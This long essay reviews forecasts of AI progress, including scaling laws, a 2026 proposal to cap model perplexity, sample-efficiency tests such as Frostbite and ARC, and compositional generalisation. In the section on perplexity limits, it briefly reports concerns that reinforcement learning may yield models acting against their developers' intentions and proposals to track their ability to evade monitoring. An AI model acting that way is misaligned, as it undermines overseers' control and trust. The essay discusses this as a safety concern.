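In his argument from the brain, Shakirov divided the cortex, its folded outer layer, by function. He assigned roughly 15% each to low-level vision, recognizing images and actions, detecting and tracking objects, and speech, and another 10% to reinforcement learning. He wrote that neural networks already performed these functions, which take up 70% of the cortex, at about human level. A further 10% controls movement, which seemed dispensable, since people born without arms and legs have written books and taught in schools. That left only 20%, for complex reasoning, tool use and language.

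The cortex is a sheet about 3 millimetres thick with a similar structure throughout, so Shakirov saw no particular reason for the remaining areas to be much harder. Networks had taken less than three years to go from winning the ImageNet contest to beating the human score. *A Neural Conversational Model* presented a promising chatbot in June 2015, and Shakirov expected human-level reasoning to follow after a similar interval, by mid-2018.

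The idea of a uniform cortex has some experimental support. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000), von Melchner, Pallas and Sur described rerouting nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets towards the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals later used that part to respond to light. Such results suggest that one learning method can work on very different inputs.

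Even if brain tissue works the same way everywhere, the problems it handles can differ greatly in difficulty, just as the same computer chip can run a calculator or a weather forecast. The amount of tissue is also a poor guide to difficulty. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet a few people born without one have learned to walk and talk. Image recognition also had ImageNet, which provided over a million labelled photographs and an agreed way to score results, while nobody had a million labelled examples of good reasoning. So the three years that image recognition took were a poor basis for predicting how long reasoning would take.

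The 70% figure was also generous, because sorting photographs into 1,000 categories is a small part of human vision. In Shakirov's own figures for noisy speech, the best system got 21.8% of words wrong, compared with 11.8% for people.

Shakirov also argued that far more money could be spent on deep learning. The best papers of the time used a few dozen graphics processors, but for half a billion dollars a country or large company could buy 64,000, each capable of about 7 trillion operations a second. For another half billion, it could train 2,000 researchers. The field also had 10 to 100 times as many researchers and companies as in 2011, so he expected more change in the next five years than in the last five.

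The hardware estimate still looks sound. Together the 64,000 processors could do 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which the processors could have done in eight days at full speed, or perhaps a month at typical efficiency. But nobody could have built GPT-3 in 2016 with money alone, because its network design dates from 2017 and few people thought that training such a large model would be worthwhile. We can use a budget to estimate the most computing a project can do, but not how many problems remain unsolved.

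### Larger models and the scaling laws

OpenAI released GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, in 2019 and announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion, in May 2020. On the Penn Treebank, GPT-2 scored about 36 and GPT-3 scored 20.5. Neither had the special training on that collection that produced the 62 in Shakirov's list. On the shuffled news sentences, GPT-2 scored 42, much worse than the 24.2 of the networks trained on such sentences in 2016, although its writing was far better than theirs. A participant in the online discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* later objected that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank".

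The range of things GPT-3 could do impressed people. According to the essay *scaling hypothesis*, many had expected the returns from greater size to diminish or even turn negative. GPT-2 had learned common tasks such as summarising, but GPT-3 could also follow directions and pick up new tasks from a few examples.

Prediction error itself did show diminishing returns, and very regular ones. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained many networks of different sizes under the same conditions, the comparison that Shakirov had lacked. With enough data, the loss L depended on the number of weights N as

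L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Increasing the number of weights tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84. A model with a loss of 3 (a perplexity of 20) would improve to a loss of 2.52 (a perplexity of about 12). Reducing the loss by the same proportion again would take another tenfold increase in weights.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind refined this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their formula also takes in D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text:

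L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the error that no model could avoid, because some of the text is unpredictable. The second term is the error from using too small a model, and the third is the error from using too little data. Besiroglu and colleagues later reanalyzed the results and found the published constants unreliable. They estimated the unavoidable error at about 1.82, but the general form of the equation still fit.

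DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Most of the avoidable error, 0.251, comes from the lack of data. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained a model called Chinchilla, with a quarter as many weights (70 billion), on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly the same amount of computing. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

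Chinchilla also scored higher than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 67.5% against 60%. A small drop in perplexity, from 7.3 to 6.9 per token, accompanied a clear improvement in ability. The pattern holds over a longer period too. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4% on the same exam, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, where guessing would earn 25%.

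Particular abilities were harder to predict than the loss. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 on adding two-digit numbers, a version with 13 billion weights got about half of the sums right and the full model got essentially all of them. The smooth curve of the loss does not show the size at which a model learns to add. The scaling laws made Shakirov's first step, from larger networks to lower perplexity, far more exact than he could have made it, but they did not make the second step, from perplexity to abilities, more exact.

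Forecasts from the same measure can differ greatly depending on that step. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains a method by Barnett and Besiroglu that estimates how long a model could write before a judge noticed that it was not human. By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor. An ideal judge gains that much evidence per token on average and needs ln 100 = 4.6 to reach odds of 100 to 1, which would take about 19 tokens. A model would need a loss almost exactly at the floor to go unnoticed for a whole scientific paper, and under the scaling laws the last bit of improvement is extremely expensive. Liu estimated that a model that produced human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output.

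But this standard is much too strict, because a paper can be correct and useful without passing for human work. Shakirov set the threshold for human-level prediction at Shannon's lower bound and forecast that models would reach it within the decade. The later method required perfect imitation and estimated that this would take an impractical amount of compute. Neither threshold is based on how well a model must predict text to do science.

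### How the forecast turned out

| Forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition reaches human level in 2016 | Right on one test: that October a Microsoft system matched professional transcribers on recorded phone calls |
| Error on ImageNet soon falls below 2% | Right, by late 2019 |
| Perplexity falls well below 10 | Late: the best model still scored about 10 on Wikipedia articles in February 2020 |
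| Chatbots show common sense in 2016 | Wrong by at least three years |
| Human-level reasoning arrives by mid-2018 | Wrong |
| Human-level AI arrives between 2021 and 2026 | Wrong on a strict definition |

The missed forecast about chatbots is the most instructive, because its reasoning was better than its date. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google, January 2020) described Meena, a chatbot with a perplexity of 10.2. People rated whether its replies made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation. Meena's combined score was 72%, compared with 86% for humans. Across versions of the chatbot, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in these ratings. Shakirov was right that lower perplexity would make chatbots more sensible, at least within one family of models trained on the same kind of data. However, Meena's perplexity was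 measured per piece of a word, so it was further from Shannon's bound than it looks. Sensible small talk is also a much lower standard than consistent reasoning.

The main forecast is difficult to score because Shakirov never attached a probability to it. Shakirov set out to show that superhuman AI was "reasonably possible" within 5 to 10 years, and elsewhere gave human-level AI a "reasonably high probability" in that time. Shakirov also wrote that serious uncertainty about the next ten years would be enough for the article's purpose of making people take the risks seriously, and was plainly right about that uncertainty. By the end of 2026, models had become extremely strong at mathematics and programming, but there was still no agreement that any one system could do the full range of intellectual tasks people can.

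### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a new use for perplexity, which was to set limits on AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that AI companies adopt common limits, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

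OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it.

OpenAI's own perplexity figures fit this view poorly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. Yet models improved greatly during the period when perplexity barely changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks an index that combines many tests, and the best score on it rose almost twice as fast after April 2024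 as before. Epoch AI links the speedup to models that reason at length and to more reinforcement learning, which comes after the training on text and does not show up in perplexity.

The flat stretch might be partly an artefact. OpenAI measured perplexity on a small sample of computer code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that this had distorted the curve. But models with the same perplexity can still differ greatly in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later model trained to reason. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of ability and o3 scored 149.

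Even if a model's makers knew its perplexity in advance, they would not know what it could do. In a post quoted by the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and was now chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its training on text. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists them.

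A limit on loss would not account for gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*: a model that never produces the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, but the model could still be highly capable. Kaplan also worried that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He wanted companies to also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research.

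Ivanov also estimated how much progress would continue despite such a limit. The study covered 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on Epoch AI's index. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web pages, which counts somewhat against Ord's suspicion. If the most advanced closed models behave in the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was not sure that they do, especially if the limit made later training the main way to improve.

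## Learning from few examples

The largest language models train on more text than a person could read in hundreds of lifetimes. Lake and colleagues had already taken neural networks' need for large amounts of data as a sign that they learn differently from people, however well they eventually score. Their argument concerns sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

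Lake and colleagues claimed that people need fewer examples than machines do and learn more from each one. A child may grasp what counts as a pineapple after seeing a few, while ImageNet supplied hundreds or thousands of pictures for each category. They acknowledged that people are slow to learn logarithms and that machines are better at combing through weather data. But they thought people were far ahead on the ordinary concepts that children learn as word meanings, and they proposed two challenges to measure the difference.

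### The Frostbite challenge

In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes before time runs out. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo. Once the igloo is complete, the player still has to reach it. The game requires planning several steps ahead, which deep Q-learning did badly.

DeepMind's network played 200 million frames of the game, or about 924 hours. The professional player had practised for about two hours, so the network had almost 500 times as much experience. It also went over each frame about eight more times during training. Its score was less than 10% of the professional's.

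Later variants reached 83% and 96%, mainly through a better choice of which experiences to replay. The 96% variant scored 172% under a more lenient way of starting the test games. Networks could therefore play Frostbite well by 2016, and the dispute was about how long they took to learn. The variant that ended at 83% was below 3.5% after two hours, at 19% after 116 hours and at 46% after 231 hours. Pressing buttons at random would get about 1.5%.

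Two of the four cognitive scientists then tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Tomer Ullman scored 3,520 points after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15. Joshua Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after about five minutes and 6,710 after no more than 20. The professional's average was 4,335. The test was informal, both players hoped for a particular result, and one good game is easier to achieve than a high average over 30. But no reasonable correction for these problems would close the gap between 20 minutes of practice and hundreds of hours.

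Lake and colleagues also listed other goals that a player might pursue in the same game:

- get the lowest possible score
- come as close as possible to 300 points without going over
- beat a friend, but only just
- finish each level at the last possible moment
- touch every ice floe once and only once
- teach someone else to play

They conjectured that a competent player could switch to any of these with little or no further practice. The network could not, because deep Q-learning trains it to estimate, for each action, how many points will follow if the player goes on to collect as many as possible. Those estimates do not show how many floes are still untouched or how to use up the clock. Even choosing the action with the lowest estimate would not reliably produce the lowest score, since each estimate is calculated for good play afterwards. A player who knows what each action does to the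 game can use that knowledge to pursue any goal. The list tests for this ability, which neither a better final score nor faster learning of the original game would demonstrate.

### The characters challenge

The second challenge was handwriting. The standard test of the time, MNIST, provided 6,000 training images of each digit, and the best networks had an error rate of only 0.2%, close to human performance. But a person who has seen an unfamiliar letter once can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, draw new versions, divide it into strokes, and invent other letters that look as if they came from the same alphabet. The challenge was to build a machine that could do all of this.

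Lake, Tenenbaum and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had already built a model, called Bayesian Program Learning, that did part of this task. It represents each character as a small program for drawing it. The program takes simple pen movements from a library, joins them into strokes, and specifies how the strokes connect, for instance that the second begins at the end of the first. Running the program again with slightly different movements produces a new version of the same character.

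To learn a letter from one picture, the model searches for programs that could have produced it and compares them with Bayes' rule:

P(program | picture) ∝ P(picture | program) × P(program)

Suppose the picture is a cross. One program draws two long strokes that intersect, and another draws four short strokes that meet in the middle. Both would produce the picture equally well. But if, judging by earlier alphabets, the first kind of program is 100 times as common (an invented figure), the model assigns it 100 times the probability. The model can then calculate how likely the first program is to have produced another handwritten letter.

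The model learned what characters are generally like from about 150 characters in five alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. It then matched people at recognising new characters from one example. When trained on the same five alphabets, the best neural networks had an error rate of 25%, compared with 5% for people. With six times as much training data, the networks' error rate was still two to three times that of people.

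The comparison slightly favours the model, because its designers built it around the fact that characters consist of pen strokes, while the networks had to work from pixels. Lake and colleagues acknowledged that some of the model's structure was built in, whereas people might learn it. The result still shows that one example can be enough if the learner starts with information about how such things are made.

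### What an adult brings to the game

An obvious objection to the Frostbite comparison is that the adult already had relevant knowledge. Most adults have played other games, and they know that ice floats and that bears are dangerous. Some advocates of deep learning also counted evolution as an immense period of training before birth. On this view, a network with the same background might learn just as fast.

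Lake and colleagues agreed that people bring prior knowledge to new tasks, and argued that this is why they learn quickly. That knowledge includes the basic grasp of objects and of other people's aims that infants show. Lake and colleagues took no firm position on how much of it was innate, but they doubted that ordinary networks would acquire it just by training on many related tasks. The evidence available in 2016 supported them. A network that had first learned 13 Atari games needed one or two million frames to reach a given score on a new game, instead of the four or five million needed without that training. But a million frames is more than four hours of play, and people reached the same scores in a few minutes.

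The appeal to evolution is hard to quantify. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes, far too little to store what our ancestors experienced over millions of years. Evolution can pass on a good starting structure and good ways of learning, which is roughly what Lake and colleagues wanted engineers to supply.

Background knowledge cannot fully explain why people need fewer examples than deep learning systems. General knowledge of the world is not much help in choosing a Go move, yet Lee Sedol became good enough to win one of his five games against AlphaGo after playing probably about 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo had learned from something like 100 million before the match, about 2,000 times as many.

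### Two hours of Atari

Researchers soon made a standard test out of the complaint about Frostbite. It gives a program 400,000 frames of each of 26 Atari games, or 1.85 hours of play, and starts it afresh for each game. The score sets random play at 0% and a human player with about two hours of practice at 100%:

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented EfficientZero, the first program to beat the human average on this test. Its mean score was 194% and its median was 109%. DeepMind's original network had scored about the same on these games with 500 times as much play.

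EfficientZero learns a model of each game. One part of the model turns the screen into a list of numbers, and another predicts how the list will change after a given action. The program can then use the model to search through possible sequences of actions, much as AlphaGo searched through Go positions. An earlier program, MuZero, did this too, but it learned its model only from rewards, its estimates of future rewards and its choices of action, which provide little information when points are rare. Ye and colleagues therefore also trained the model to make its predicted list match the one computed from the actual next screen. Each list contains at least a few hundred numbers, while a reward is only one. Without this change, the mean score was only 88%.

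This supports the idea that an internal model speeds up learning, although EfficientZero learned its models and had no built-in notion of objects. But a later program, described in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), learned quickly without using a model to plan. It outscored the human on 12 of the 26 games, compared with 14 for EfficientZero.

Results also vary widely between games. On Breakout, where the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, EfficientZero scored over 1,400% of the human level, which contributed 55 percentage points to its mean of 194%. On Frostbite it scored about 5%, with 296 points to the human's 4,335. On Alien, a maze game, it scored about 8%, which *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) raised to about 15% five years later. Learning from two hours of play also takes the computer much longer than two hours. The program in *Accurate and Efficient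 World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), one of the faster ones, needs 17 hours on a graphics card to learn from 1.85 hours of Breakout.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can learn from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. Suppose someone types "otter: blick, hammer: dax, sparrow: blick, saw:" into a model. A good model continues with "dax", although the two labels are made up and nobody has stated the rule. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it became famous with GPT-3 in 2020. What the model learns about the labels is held in the numbers it computes while reading the prompt.

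The main mechanism is attention, the same weighted lookup that memory networks used to find the football. In a simplified account, an early layer adds information about the preceding word to each label's position, so the position of "dax" holds something like "comes after a tool". After the final colon, the model has to predict the label for a saw. A later layer compares what is needed there with the information at earlier positions, gives most of the weight to the position of "dax", and copies that label into the prediction.

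Researchers at Anthropic described the simplest version of this circuit in 2021 and named it the induction head. It looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. In small models it appeared quite suddenly during training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. Next-word prediction favors such circuits because documents are full of lists, tables and repeated names, and a model that works out the pattern of the current document predicts the rest better. Slow training of the weights therefore produces a model that can also learn, much faster, from the text it is given.

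But models may learn less from the examples than they seem to. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in such prompts with random ones, and accuracy barely fell. On familiar tasks, the models had apparently used the examples mainly to recognise the task and the form the answers should take. However, *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) found that large enough models would follow swapped labels, calling a favourable review "negative" if the examples labelled such reviews that way. Those models must have learned something from the examples, since their earlier training would have led them to give the opposite answer.

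Lake and colleagues listed learning to learn among the ingredients that networks lacked, and doubted that training on many tasks would provide it. Such training largely did provide it for tasks that can be written down.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made sample efficiency the definition of intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) restates it as the efficiency with which a system acquires a new skill from limited experience of the task. In simplified form, Chollet's measure is the average over many tasks of

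D / (P + E)

where D is how far the task goes beyond what the learner has already met, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is its experience of the task. A chess program with thousands of hand-written rules has a large P, and one that has played millions of games against itself has a large E, so neither is very intelligent by this measure, however well it plays.

In principle, including P answers the objection about the adult's background, but nobody knows how to measure P for a person or a language model. Chollet therefore designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that should need only the knowledge small children have, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

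The following puzzle is a simplified version of one in the original collection. G is a green cell, Y is a yellow cell, and a dot is a black cell.

| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G G G G . | G G G G . | . G G G . | . G G G . | G G G G . |
| G . . G . | G Y Y G . | . G . . . | . G . . . | G . . G . |
| G G G G . | G G G G . | . G G G . | . G G G . | G . . G . |
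| . . . . . | . . . . . | . . . . . | . . . . . | G G G G . |

The first example fits several rules. Perhaps certain positions in the second row always turn yellow, or black cells turn yellow if they have green directly above and below them. The second example rules out both, because black cells that meet these conditions stay black. Its green shape is open on the right, which suggests that only fully enclosed cells turn yellow. In the test grid, the four black cells inside the green square should turn yellow. None of them has green both above and below it, so a solver using the above-and-below rule would leave them black.

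### How the ARC tests fell

According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the original puzzles stayed below 20% until 2024, when the best of over 1,430 teams in that year's contest reached 55.5%. One successful technique was to train the network further on each puzzle's examples before it answered. Chollet and colleagues then made a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest, which limited computing power, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle.

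The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain that the player gets a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the player uses on each level with the number people used when they first saw it. A score of 100% means the player completed every level in no more actions than the human baseline. The test is close to the Frostbite challenge, except that the games advance only when the player acts.

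The table shows the results that ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, and others have reported for leading models.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
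| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures for the standard setup, on which Fable 5.2 leads, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July how much these changes affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Chollet responded, in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that it was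 fair to use general settings open to all customers but not software made specially for the test. The adapted setup seems better for comparing models with people, who do not forget their reasoning after every move, but the standard one makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's workings as logical rules, in a shorthand it had developed itself, and used them to plan. Zeng and colleagues got this behaviour from earlier models without changing any weights. Their software makes a model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Fable 5 for games where Opus did badly, the software scored 99% on the public games. A system with such a program can in principle plan for the lowest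 score as easily as for the highest, which is the flexibility that the listed Frostbite goals require.

Lake and colleagues had hoped for a combination of neural networks and learned programs. This is one, although the networks write the programs as text, with no special representation built in. Marcus, who had argued for symbolic models of the world for years, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was less sure how robust the ability was, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

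The games may also be less new to the models than they seem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully built puzzle sets lose value once companies train on data aimed at them. Its games are harder to memorise because the hidden ones differ from the public ones, but practice on similar games could still teach a model what to expect. This would increase P in Chollet's formula, but the score would not show the increase.

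Practice of that kind is only part of the explanation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available language model and limited to a single graphics card for the games. It tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. Its weights don't change in response to the test games, so everything it learns about a particular game comes from playing it. Its best version scored 75.56%.

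### Counting all the training

The ARC-AGI-3 score counts the actions a model takes in a game but not its earlier training. By a common estimate, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is at least 10,000 times as many. Yann LeCun argues, however, that this comparison leaves out the far larger amount of data a child takes in through the eyes.

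Some successes on these puzzles needed less text. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. That is well above o3's 3% but far below the contest winner's 91.25%.

Lake and colleagues' claim has held up well as an account of how people learn. No known network acquires language from as few words as a child hears, and programs that learn from scratch still fall far short of people on games such as Alien. The claim has held up much less well as a reason to expect that machines would stay slow at new tasks, because a company can pay for one large training run and then use the same weights for millions of tasks, each of which may need only a few examples. The need for many examples remains a problem where a skill is hard to describe in text and each attempt takes real time, as when a robot has to learn to handle an unfamiliar material.

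## Combining known parts in new ways

People need few examples partly because they can combine each new thing they learn with what they already know. Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "dax and then sing". Researchers call this compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts learned separately. Critics had argued since the 1980s that neural networks lacked it, and blamed the networks' design rather than a shortage of data.

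### The argument from systematicity

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, gives the best-known version of this argument. They pointed out that any native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity and contrasted it with the knowledge of a tourist who has memorised a phrase book. The tourist may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

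Unlike a tourist who has only memorized phrases, speakers of a language build sentences from parts, so they can rearrange "John loves the girl" to say "The girl loves John." Similarly, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts have parts too. On their account, the mind has separate symbols for John, the girl and loving, and its operations depend on how these are arranged.

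A network need not represent anything this way. Suppose it has one unit for "John as the lover" and another for "the girl as the loved one", and represents the thought that John loves the girl by activating both. The thought that the girl loves John requires two different units, and the network could have the first pair without the second. Training could supply all four, but the network would then be able to represent both thoughts only because its training happened to cover both, whereas people who can think one can always think the other.

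Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument assumed networks had no structured representations, although several researchers had already tried to build networks that did. Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated this objection, arguing that such a network would merely be the hardware for a symbol system, as brain cells presumably are. This answer protects their theory of the mind, but it also means their argument sets no limit on what networks can do. For AI, the important question is whether ordinary training produces structured representations.

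### Extending a rule beyond the examples

Gary Marcus made the complaint easier to test. He argued that networks interpolate among their training examples but do not extend a rule beyond them. His standard example is the identity function, whose output is a copy of its input. The network is trained only on even numbers written in binary, so the last digit is always 0.

| Number | Input | Correct output | Network's output |
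|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (training) | 010 | 010 | 010 |
| 4 (training) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 (training) | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 7 (new) | 111 | 111 | 110 |

After seeing only even binary numbers copied, most people would copy a 7 correctly, but a simple network with a separate output unit for each digit turns it into a 6. Backpropagation adjusts each weight in proportion to the value that passes through it. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so the weights attached to it never change from their small random starting values. Meanwhile, the last output unit learns to give 0 whatever the other digits are. A 1 in the last position therefore has almost no effect.

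The network would also get 3 wrong, although 3 lies between 2 and 4. "Between" therefore has to refer to the numbers in the form the network receives them, and in that form a number ending in 1 is outside the range of the training examples, which all end in 0. The examples also fit the rule "copy the first two digits and write 0", so the network's answer is consistent with the data, though a person would guess differently.

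The failure depends on the design. If the number were entered as a single quantity, a network with one weight would learn to set that weight to 1 and would copy 7 correctly. If the same weights handled every digit, what the network learned from the first two digits would also apply to the third. Language models use the same weights at every position in a text. Marcus's example shows that some networks cannot extend a simple rule, not that all networks fail to. In 2018 he still listed the problem among ten concerns about deep learning. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) summarises it as failure in situations that differ even slightly from those in training.

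### Concepts and percepts

Sarah Constantin made a broader version of the complaint in a 2017 essay, *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, which distinguished percepts from concepts. A percept is a cluster of data points that resemble one another by some measure, such as pictures whose pixels nearly match. A concept is a type of thing that stays the same when the description of the data changes.

To use the statement "All men are mortal", a system whose data are images of 64 × 64 pixels has to pick out the men in them. If a better camera then supplies images of 128 × 128 pixels, every data point changes, but the men are the same, so whatever was true of all of them should still hold. Constantin thought nobody knew how to make a machine's categories still apply after such a change. Without concepts, in this view, a machine could not reason about "all" and "there exists", so human-level AI would need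 a conceptual breakthrough as well as larger networks.

Constantin doubted that a network could work out concepts for itself without anyone knowing how. Engineers had designed even image-recognition networks using what people knew about images, for instance that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

A participant in an online discussion objected that the essay gave no evidence that networks lacked concepts, and showed only that people did not know how to write one down. The participant asked what a network would have to do to change a sceptic's mind, and suggested some examples. In one experiment, researchers averaged a network's internal vectors for pictures of faces with glasses, and used the result to add glasses to another face without changing the rest of it. In another, a network that had learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked whether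 a review was favourable. Another participant was unimpressed, because the tone of a review obviously helps to predict its words.

The objection was fair, since training might produce something that nobody knows how to write down. But neither experiment met Constantin's own standard, because each used only one kind of data. The prediction about logic has held up less well, since language models are now very good at mathematics, which is full of statements about "all" and "there exists".

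### A small language of commands

Later in 2017, Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* introduced a more direct test using SCAN, a miniature language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps. "Around right" means turning right and then performing the action, four times over.

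Each model had two networks. The first read a command word by word and condensed it into a vector, and the second turned the vector into actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs and varied which commands they held back for the test.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
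| "Turn left" alone, and everything without it | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and everything without it | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks did not just memorise commands, since one of them reached about 93% accuracy after seeing only 4% of the language. But after learning "jump", "run" and "run twice", the networks almost never got "jump twice" right.

"Turn left" was easier because left turns also occur in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen that action in many combinations. They had seen a jump only by itself, and this difference shows in their internal vectors. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, "run" scored 0.73 with "look", but "jump" scored only 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so it did not apply what it had learned about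 "twice" to "jump". This is close to what Constantin described, and it is the sort of evidence the objector had found missing.

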